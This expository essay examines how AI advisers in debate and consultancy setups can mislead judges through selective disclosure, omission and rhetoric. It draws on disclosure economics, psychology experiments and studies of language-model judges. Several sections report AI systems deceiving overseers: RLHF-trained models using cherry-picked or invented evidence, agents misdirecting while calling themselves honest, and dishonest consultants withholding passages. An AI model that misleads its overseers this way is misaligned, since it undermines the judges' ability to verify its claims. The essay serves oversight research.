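Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the adviser has some choice in how to argue for it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can use evidence that also hints that somebody neglected the bridge's maintenance, which the judge was not asked to decide. In the ship's case, an adviser could discredit the certificate with the yard invoice or with a letter in which the owner hurried the surveyor. Either might be enough, but the letter would also make the owner look guilty.

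Holland and colleagues study a form of cross-examination in which the adviser reports a probability for each step and the opponent objects if a report is too far off. An adviser can shift every report slightly in one direction, by too little to justify an objection, and still win about as often. The direction of the shift carries information about the second question, in an amount proportional to the number of steps.

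Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady bias, so a window of 100 steps can expose a bias about a tenth as large as a single step can, though the judge has to do more work to audit it. Their proof also concerns how much the transcript reveals about the second question, not whether it misleads anyone, although an adviser could presumably use the same freedom to suggest something false. The remedy would not help against an adviser who picks the letter over the invoice, because a choice between two genuine documents has no numerical error to average.

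### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, software can check every step, so nobody has to find the faulty one. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results.

Human checking is slower and less certain. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. In a more recent case, an earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, which three of the paper's present authors found and corrected.

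In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 150 days. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

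A reader has to check that line, which should say that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Lean would catch some mistakes in it. For example, without the word "positive" the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, so no valid proof would exist. But if the line included a condition that no numbers could meet, the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the line matches the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps.

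The reader also has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that made Lean accept a tiny invalid proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had also run its proof through two independent external checkers, a sensible precaution because separately written programs are less likely to share a bug.

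Software could likewise check that the 256 pump readings add up to 9,600, and the judge would then only have to confirm that the readings match the record. "The captain knew of the crack" is much harder to check this way. Somebody would first have to define "knew", and the proof would need premises such as "the moisture came through a crack". Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, but the judge would still have to find out whether the premises are true.

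## Counterevidence that is left out

An adviser whose premises are all true can still mislead a judge by leaving out the page that would overturn the conclusion. Suppose the captain's defender quotes the surveyor's certificate in full, gives its date and page, and claims only that a surveyor passed the hull the day before the ship sailed. The quotation is genuine, relevant, and supports the claim. But the defender never mentions the yard invoice, so the judge has no statement about it to check.

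*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the same difficulty with summaries by language models, where missing information leaves nothing in the text to inspect. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, uses the term "strategic omission" for cases where a model withholds information because revealing it would undermine the model's objectives.

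A one-page account of a 200-page file omits nearly everything, so leaving something out is not in itself a fault. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for checking summaries of hospital records, counts information as omitted only if it belongs in the summary and the summary does not cover it. A judge without the source has to hear of a fact before deciding whether it belongs in an adviser's account. If somebody else brings up a fact, the judge can check whether the adviser covered it.

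### Three items out of twenty

Suppose the ship's file contains 20 items of evidence about whether the captain knew of the crack. Each item independently favours "he knew" with probability 0.6 if he knew and 0.4 if he did not. An adviser shows the judge three items, and all three favour "he knew".

If the three were drawn at random, each would multiply the odds that he knew by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Together they would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raise a judge's probability that he knew from 50% to 77%.

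If the adviser read all 20 and picked these three, the judge has learned only that the file contains at least three favourable items. The chance of that is over 99.99% if the captain knew and 99.6% if he did not. The judge should therefore multiply the odds that the captain knew by only 1.004, which moves the probability from 50% to 50.1%.

Evidence selected by an adviser becomes informative when the adviser has to show a lot of it. The table gives the factor by which the judge should raise the odds when every item shown is favourable.

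| Items shown | Drawn at random | Chosen by the adviser from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 58 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 130 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 438 | 78 |

Ten chosen items provide about as much evidence as three random ones. Chosen items are also weaker evidence when they come from a larger file. Three items chosen from a file of five would multiply the odds by 2.2, and three from a file of ten by 1.2. Theorists have found a similar effect in more general models. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Rappoport that an audience should respond less favourably to someone it expects to have more information. A language model that has read the whole file has more to choose from than a clerk who has skimmed it, so the judge should discount the model's three best quotations more heavily.

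The calculation treats all items as equally strong, but real evidence varies in strength. A signed letter in which the captain orders a sailor to paint over the crack would be strong evidence even if the adviser had searched every page for it, because such a letter would be unlikely to turn up in the file of a captain who knew nothing. The judge should ask how likely an adviser would be to find evidence this strong if the claim were false.

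An adviser who is free to choose a side also gives the judge some information by choosing. Suppose the adviser counts all 20 items, argues for the answer that more of them support, and tosses a coin if they split evenly. The chosen answer will be right 81% of the time. But the judge could be right just as often by following the choice of side alone, without seeing the three items, and would be trusting the adviser to have counted honestly.

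### How scepticism can force disclosure

So far the adviser has had room for only three items. If the adviser could instead have shown any number but stopped at three, the judge should suspect that the other 17 favour the captain. If they do, the whole file lowers the odds that he knew by a factor of about 292 (1.5¹⁴).

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the general argument, known as unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a shipyard grades every hull from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A ship's owner can show a buyer the grade or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

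1. If buyers took silence to mean an average hull, grade 3, owners with a 4 or a 5 would show their grades.
2. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so owners with a 3 would show theirs.
3. Silence would now mean a 1 or a 2, and owners with a 2 would show theirs.
4. Only owners with a 1 would have nothing to gain by speaking, so silence would reveal the grade anyway.

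*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes the same sequence for firms deciding what to tell investors. In Milgrom's version, *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

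A judge can apply this to a particular question, for example by asking the captain's defender how the surveyor examined the forward plate and saying in advance that the certificate will count for nothing without a reply. A defender who has evidence of a proper examination will then produce it.

Milgrom's result depends on disclosure being free and on the buyer being able to detect any withholding. The first condition can be relaxed somewhat. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), costs prevent full disclosure only when they are so high that some parties would rather have the audience believe the worst about them than disclose. An adviser limited to 150 words may well leave out a minor point to save space, so the judge should infer little from its absence.

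### When the judge does not know what exists

Detection is the bigger problem for a judge who cannot see the file. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a second surveyor wrote a report, which is equally likely to help or hurt the captain's defender. The defender will produce a helpful report and hide a harmful one. If the judge hears nothing about a second report, the probability that the defender is hiding one is

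(*p*/2) / (1 − *p*/2).

If the judge knows that a report exists, the probability that a silent defender is hiding a damaging one is 100%, and hiding it gains the defender nothing. If the report exists only with probability *p*, that figure falls to 33% at *p* = 0.5 and 11% at *p* = 0.2. A defender with a damaging report can then pass for an honest defender who has none. The judge could assume the worst anyway, but this would punish every honest defender who has no report to produce.

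Scepticism therefore works best for documents that must exist. A ship's log should have an entry for every day, and a surveyor who issues a certificate has presumably kept notes. Before hearing any argument, the judge could list the documents such a file should contain and ask for the relevant ones, though few judges would think to list the yard invoice.

The number of items may not be fixed in advance either. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender can run further experiments, and the audience learns of each one only if the sender discloses its result. A shipowner could hire surveyors until one passed the hull. If each surveyor had a 30% chance of missing the crack, five independent surveys would produce at least one clean certificate 83% of the time.

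The judge also cannot rely on an argument because it looks balanced. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* describes a model by Gao (2025) in which the sender sometimes discloses bad news so that the selection resembles what a better situation would have produced. In a file of 20 items, about 12 should favour "he knew" if he did know. An adviser with room for ten could show six in favour and four against, which would look just like a fair sample from such a file.

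### Advisers with opposing interests

Courts rely partly on competition between the parties to bring out what one side would hide. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works, assuming that parties can withhold information but not falsify it. A judge who reasons strategically, and knows both what the evidence could be about and what each party wants, may not need competition, because the judge's scepticism can force the parties to disclose. A judge without these advantages cannot generally rely on competition alone, but competition can make up for their absence if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

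According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, everything is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A two-sided debate about the captain seems to meet this condition, because the captain's defender gains by showing more of the file whenever the judge's estimate is too high, and the other adviser gains by doing so whenever it is too low.

Limiting what each adviser can show weakens this result. If each may show three of the 20 items, both can find three that support their side in more than 99% of files. The judge will then see three items on each side and learn almost nothing about which side has more. The advisers would have to argue about the totals, and the judge can test those claims by sampling from a tally.

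The advisers' interests may also overlap. Suppose the captain and the mate were smuggling together, and one adviser works for each of them. If a page of the file shows that nobody opened the forward hold because of the contraband, neither adviser will mention that page, although it would help the judge interpret the invoice.

### Judges who can verify only a little

Economists have also studied what a judge should do with time to check only a small part of the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts, and the listener can check only one.

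For example, suppose a shipowner wants permission to sail, and a harbour master can inspect either the hull or the pumps, but not both. The hull and the pumps each have a score that is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the ship is fit to sail if the scores add up to at least 1. A harbour master who inspects one at random and lets the ship sail if it scores at least 0.5 will be wrong 25% of the time.

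If the owner chooses which score to show, the harbour master always sees the better one. With the bar still at 0.5, the error rate stays at 25%, but every error now lets an unfit ship sail. Raising the bar to 2/3 reduces the error rate to about 17%, so the owner's choice helps the harbour master if the bar is higher. This works because an owner who shows the hull score also reveals that the pumps score no better.

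Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier paper *Debates and Decisions* (2001) concerns a judge who wants to side with the majority of five items but has time to hear only two. Each item favours one side or the other, so there are 32 possible files. Suppose a single adviser argues for "he knew" and can win by presenting any two favourable items. The adviser then wins wrongly in the ten files that contain exactly two favourable items.

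The judge can make fewer errors by numbering the items first and accepting two favourable ones only if both come from items 1 to 3 or both from items 4 and 5. An adviser with three favourable items always has such a pair. An adviser with only two has such a pair in four of the ten files, so the errors fall from ten to four. They fall to three if an opponent can answer one item with another, under a suitable rule about which items can answer which.

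In both examples the judge gains by committing to a rule before seeing the evidence. With the ship's file, the judge could require that both the log and the pump record for 2 May support the case against the captain. This would stop the adviser from picking whichever two documents look worst.

### How people respond to one-sided evidence

People make too little allowance for evidence they have not seen, even when they know it exists. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted. Others read only a neutral background, or the background and one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 people who had read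 both sides voted for the plaintiff.

The experimenters tried to make it easy for students to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly told students that the voters had read both sides, and the arguments added no facts to those in the background. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's and 11.3 among those who read both.

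Students who had read only one side's arguments were also slightly more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number were 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. A one-sided story is more coherent, which probably makes it feel more certain.

The effect was larger in a version with 203 students that used videos of actors arguing each side for nearly four minutes. Predictions averaged 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's speech alone and 7.7 after the defendant's alone. In a final experiment with 149 students, half first rated how weak or strong the arguments they had not seen would be compared with those they had. This reduced the gap between the two groups of predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so the bias came mainly from not thinking about that side.

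In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) measured the same neglect in a task with an exact right answer. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if needed to bring the total to three.

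In one round, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four average 130. But participants knew that there were six numbers and that the computer would have shown any others above 100, so each of the two missing numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90. Counting each as 70 brings the average of all six to 110. The 74 participants in this group gave answers that averaged 119. A control group of 38 saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and their answers averaged 110.

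Over all rounds combined, the answers of participants who had to infer the hidden numbers fell roughly halfway between the right answer and the plain average of the numbers they could see, though many participants either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half. Harder arithmetic increased it, which suggests that a judge busy with a complicated argument is especially likely to forget about missing evidence.

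Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on what the sender discloses. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders predicted this accurately, so it made sense for them to withhold bad news.

Receivers in that experiment were too trusting without repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can help. But Enke gave one group feedback on six rounds and found no improvement in the next eight. A judge who decides a few cases a year and rarely learns the truth probably cannot rely on experience to become less trusting.

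These experiments probably understate the problem for a judge of the ship's file. The students in Brenner and colleagues' study could have worked out the missing arguments from the background, and Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show, but nobody could work out the yard invoice from the surveyor's certificate. A judge can still use the same remedy by writing down how strong the unseen case is likely to be before settling on a probability.

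### Omission by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models often left out limits on scope and overgeneralised the conclusions when summarising scientific studies, according to *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in financial analysis. A judge who sees only such a summary could easily think the finding is stronger than it is.

Training can make selective argument worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to assess each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. On QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that the hidden-story experiments use, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points. Some of the trained models' arguments relied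 on cherry-picked evidence, and others on invented evidence. Those models are now old and developers have changed their training methods, so the figure shows only what this kind of training could do in 2024.

More recent agents also mislead mainly without lying. *Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. Most deceived, more often by misdirection than by false claims. Of the agents tested, 66 misdirected without making any specific false claim, and 28 did not deceive at all. Even when agents made false claims, they usually started from something true, such as real earlier work, and drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted. Agents that misdirected often described their own behaviour as honest because they had invented nothing, so asking an adviser whether its argument is honest would reveal little.

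Models are also poor at noticing what is missing, even when they have the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes of medical consultations, which AI "scribes" now write in large numbers. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

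AI judges of eight designs read the transcript and scored the notes. They scored the flawed copy below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%). Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote did not solve the problem. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to AI judges.

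Splitting the search for omissions into smaller checks helped. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

Karkehabadi and colleagues instead change one fact in the source, leave the summary as it is, and measure how far the summary's probability falls under a language model. In the ship's case, a tool could change "Forward hold not entered" to "Forward hold entered at noon". If the probability of the adviser's summary hardly changes, the summary probably does not cover the point. Somebody first has to choose the fact to test, so the method would suit a judge who already suspects that the hold matters.

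*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models on news previews that mislead by omission. Larger models were more accurate overall but still leaned towards calling previews fair. Models that reasoned step by step caught more misleading previews but also wrongly flagged more fair ones. In fact-checking, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a "conflicting" verdict for mixed or cherry-picked evidence and found that the judges used it too rarely.

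### When an opponent's silence is good evidence

Suppose an adviser claims that the surveyor examined the whole hull, and the opponent does not reply. If four conditions hold, the opponent's silence is good evidence that nothing in the file contradicts the claim.

- **Access:** The opponent has read the same file, including the relevant page.
- **Motive:** The opponent gains by exposing the error.
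- **Skill:** The opponent can recognise that the page matters and explain why.
- **Room:** The opponent had a turn after the claim, with enough space to answer it.

If counterevidence exists, the chance that the opponent produces it is roughly the product of the chances that each of the four conditions holds, given that the earlier ones do. If each chance is 90%, the opponent produces it about 66% of the time. A judge who started at 50% that counterevidence exists should then drop to 26% if the opponent produces none. If each chance is 99%, the judge should drop to 4%. But if three are 99% and the fourth is 30%, the judge should drop only to 41%, so one unlikely condition can make the opponent's silence nearly worthless as evidence.

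Whether the opponent had room to reply is the easiest condition to check, because the judge can see it in the transcript. Nobody can answer a claim that first appears in the final round, so the judge can't infer anything from silence about it. An opponent who spent all 150 words on the mate's log may have decided that the certificate was less important, and the judge should not treat silence about the certificate as agreement.

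Even a rival may lack a motive to present counterevidence. The captain's defender may not rebut a false claim that the captain was drunk on 1 May, because the page that disproves it describes him inspecting the forward plate that afternoon. The opponent's skill is the hardest to judge, particularly if the opponent and the adviser are copies of the same model. Both may read the yard invoice and fail to connect it with the survey.

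The judge can ask the opponent directly whether anything in the file suggests that the surveyor did not see the forward plate, instead of interpreting the opponent's silence. This gives the opponent room to answer and removes the excuse that other points mattered more. An opponent who answers "no" has also made a claim that someone can later prove false, and the judge can penalise a false denial more fairly than an oversight.

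### Remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in who has to find the missing evidence.

| Remedy | Who finds the evidence | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | A second adviser | A second full reading of the file, and a longer exchange | Both advisers may miss or hide the same page |
| A duty to disclose | The adviser who would rather hide it | Audits by someone who can read the file | The judge cannot see most breaches |
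| Lookups the judge chooses | The judge | One lookup per place inspected | The judge may not know where to look |
| A demand for more evidence | The adviser | More items for the judge to read | Works only if favourable items can run out |

An opponent who knows about the yard invoice can cite the page it is on. Finding it requires a second reading of the file, which is expensive if an expert has to do it, but much less so if a second language model can. The judge also has to hear misleading objections along with good ones.

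The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct require a lawyer who appears before a court without the other side present to reveal all the material facts the lawyer knows, including unfavourable ones. A consultancy could likewise require the adviser to present the strongest evidence against the answer it argues for.

Such a duty needs enforcement. If an auditor reads one file in ten and catches any breach in it, the penalty must be more than ten times what the adviser gains by hiding evidence to deter breaches. But Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who must pay damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value, and finds that raising the damages or the chance of being caught makes the seller disclose less often. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the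 seller stays silent. The result depends on the damages going to the buyer, so a fine paid to someone else might not have this effect.

The parties must also agree on what is material. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, and the models' agreement was barely above chance (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. A judge who imposes a duty to disclose should therefore describe what counts as material, for example any record of who entered the forward hold. Without a length limit, an adviser could also comply by listing 60 pages and leaving the judge to find the invoice among them.

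Lookups are valuable because the adviser does not choose them. In the 20-item file, a judge who reads three random items and sides with the majority is right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for a judge who sees three items chosen by an adviser assigned to a side. Reading all 20 would raise the judge's accuracy to 81%. But this assumes that somebody has already separated the relevant items from the rest of the file. If the 20 items are on 20 different pages out of 200, three random pages will include none of them 73% of the time.

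Advisers may also adapt to checking. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models one sender addressing many people who can pay to verify the facts. In this model, the sender releases less informative material when verification is cheaper. An adviser who expects lookups might similarly make vaguer claims. A judge can discourage this by giving little weight to claims that no lookup could test.

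Even in a consultancy with no lookups, the judge can keep asking for more favourable evidence. Three selected items prove almost nothing, but an adviser who can produce 15 favourable items out of 20 has a strong case. *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* (Honryo) models a sender who reveals hard evidence one piece at a time. Each piece lowers the sender's payoff, and delay lowers the decision maker's. The sender chooses when to give up, and the decision maker chooses when to stop listening. The judge of the ship's file would spend more time reading with each request, and an adviser could produce more items by splitting one document into several.

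The remedies work better together. The adviser could submit an index of every item that bears on the captain's knowledge, marked for or against, and the opponent could add anything missing. The judge would then look up items chosen at random from the index, which would avoid irrelevant pages. A consultancy has no opponent, so a search tool would have to find the missing items, but a search for "survey" or "crack" would miss the yard invoice, which contains neither word.

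## Where judges were misled in experiments

In two of the hidden-story experiments, researchers reviewed the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer and recorded why. Their records show how often omissions and weak quotations misled the judges. Judges also made mistakes that had little to do with the evidence, such as stopping too soon, and experiments from 2026 have examined some of these more closely.

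### Results with a hidden story

In the earliest experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates between people on QuALITY questions. Neither one nor two turns of argument made the judges significantly more accurate, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) groups these studies with work in which the judge could see the text, so the result may not apply to a judge who sees only quotations.

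Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. They recruited 19 people as advisers and judges, including 12 from New York University's debate team. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

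Seeing more verified text did not make up for the lack of an opponent. The consultants showed their judges 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for the debaters, because they quoted more in each round and consultancies lasted longer (4.0 rounds compared with 2.7). Yet under the experiment's scoring rule, consultancy judges averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by stopping immediately at even odds. Debate judges averaged −0.89.

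In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human advisers with GPT-4-Turbo and had 21 people judge 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy, which is surprising because judges could have asked about whatever was still unclear.

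Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, mainly by generating several drafts of each argument and having a model pick the most convincing. The judge became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Picking the best draft helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer, perhaps because the models already argued well for right answers.

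The judge in that comparison was an AI model, GPT-4-Turbo. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described what seems to be the same study and said that consultants could exploit its judge far too easily, because it believed them about 90% of the time. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used a judge trained to give better-calibrated probabilities. Judges still became more accurate as debaters improved, and only debate showed a significant trend of this kind.

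Some evidence suggests that skilled consultants mislead human judges more often too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4 consultants. GPT-4 argued badly for answers it could identify as wrong. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the human figure is probably the better guide to how often a current model could fool a judge.

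### What the wrong verdicts had in common

The percentages in the two studies' error tables are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies for Michael and colleagues, and with 57 in debates and 104 in consultancies for Khan and colleagues. The table below groups the main causes of these errors by the three questions a judge can ask about a claim. The 2023 columns come from Michael and colleagues and the 2024 columns from Khan and colleagues. A dash means the study did not use the category or the category could not apply.

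| Question | Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy, 2023 | Debate, 2023 | Consultancy, 2024 | Debate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the words there? | Honest adviser used unverified quotations | – | – | 3% | 0% |
| Do they support the claim? | Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| | Correct answer was hard to show by quotation | – | – | 5% | 26% |
| | Judge made an invalid leap of logic | – | – | 4% | 2% |
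| What did the adviser leave out? | Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| | Honest adviser used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| | Honest adviser did not properly answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| None of the three | Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| | Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
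| | Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| | Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| | Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | – | 14% | – |

A wrong verdict can have several causes, so these percentages can add up to more than 100%. In Michael and colleagues' full list, the percentages for debate total 242%, or about 2.4 causes per error. The samples are also small. The 46% for poor use of evidence is 11 of 24 debates, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 65%.

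The two studies' results are more similar as shares of all sessions than as shares of errors. Judges reached a wrong verdict after failing to get key evidence from the consultant in about 14% of consultancies in 2023 and 16% in 2024. The honest adviser's poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 7% of debates in 2023 and 8% in 2024. The gap between 52% and 74% is therefore largely because the 2023 judges made more mistakes of other kinds.

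Invented quotations caused almost none of the errors because both studies had software that certified quotations. The results therefore don't show whether advisers would quote honestly without that software.

In about 15 of the 57 wrong debate verdicts from 2024, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in about eight it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. For example, a reader may realise over many pages that a character is jealous, although the text never mentions jealousy. The opposing adviser needs to quote only one line that seems to suggest something else. Judges are usually right to distrust an important claim that has no quotation to support it, but in these cases doing so favours the wrong answer. A more skilful honest adviser could help only up to a point, for example by quoting several small signs and explaining what they have in common.

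**Omission.** Khan and colleagues describe judges who questioned dishonest consultants to draw out contrary evidence and often failed. As disclosure theory would predict, when a consultant produced nothing, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

In debates, the honest adviser could show the decisive passage but often chose a worse one or repeated an old quotation. The judge then lacked the evidence, just as when a consultant withholds it. Greater skill should make this mistake rarer in debate, while in consultancy it would make evidence harder to extract. Michael and colleagues see this as a reason to expect debate to hold up better as AI advisers improve. They add that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the prediction still needs testing.

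### Mistakes that better evidence would not have prevented

In nine of the 24 wrong debate verdicts from 2023, the judge missed an argument that the honest adviser had made clearly and supported with a quotation. An argumentation scheme or a better quotation tool would not have helped unless it also made the judge read more carefully.

Some judges also stopped too early. Six of the 24 decided after a single round, before either adviser had answered the other's opening. Two more stopped immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could reply to the reasoning that had changed them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to avoid this mistake.

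When Khan and colleagues extended debates to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo did not become more accurate as a judge, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became noticeably less accurate after the second round. But in consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, perhaps because repeated questioning made the model judge less likely to agree with the consultant.

A judge's confidence is some guide to whether the verdict is right. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. But judges can be overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time.

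Using several judges also reduces careless errors. Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, and raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, combining verdicts cannot make up for a page that no adviser has shown to any of the judges.

### Changing the rhetoric while keeping the facts

Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge in only 8% of the errors in 2023, but researchers may miss such cases because judges may not know what persuaded them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by changing how one side argued.

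One experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. A language model wrote debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. Each side described the scene, made its case and then replied to the other. The human judges had not read the stories.

The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story and 64 altered versions. In each altered version, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The four weaknesses were giving too much weight to early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting technical-sounding language and preferring longer arguments. They left the other side's text and the facts of the story unchanged. Half the alterations helped the side accusing the culprit, and the rest helped the side accusing the innocent suspect.

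After exclusions, 369 people had each judged one debate. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The measure of this shift is

Δ = ½ [P(A wins when A is altered) − P(A wins when B is altered)],

where A is the side that speaks first and B is its opponent. Judges chose A about 67% of the time when the researchers had altered A's arguments and about 50% of the time when they had altered B's. Half of that difference is about 8.5 points, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

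The alterations helped true and false accusations alike, so the 8.6-point shift could have had little net effect on judges' accuracy. The alterations would make judges less accurate if dishonest advisers used them more than honest ones, which seems likely because an adviser with good evidence needs them less.

The result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Before the study, six language models judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept a version only if it moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it. Lengthening the arguments had the largest estimated effect of the four alterations, at 11.1 points, but the longer arguments also contained an additional supporting reason. The other three effects ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points, and none of the four was statistically significant by itself.

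Few judges could tell what the researchers had done. Only 88 people (30%) correctly named the altered side, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The 33 who also recognised the kind of alteration chose the altered side 46% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, but that gap could be chance. Liu and colleagues asked about tricks only after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call its arguments manipulative, so these results don't show that noticing a trick protects a judge from it.

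Of the 242 judges who gave an explanation, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other considerations, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This suggests that judges might do better by concentrating on physical evidence. In the ship's case, they would pay more attention to whether anyone entered the forward hold than to whether the captain wanted to leave on time. But this is only a correlation. Physical evidence may just have happened to point to the culprit in these four stories, and nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for it makes them more accurate.

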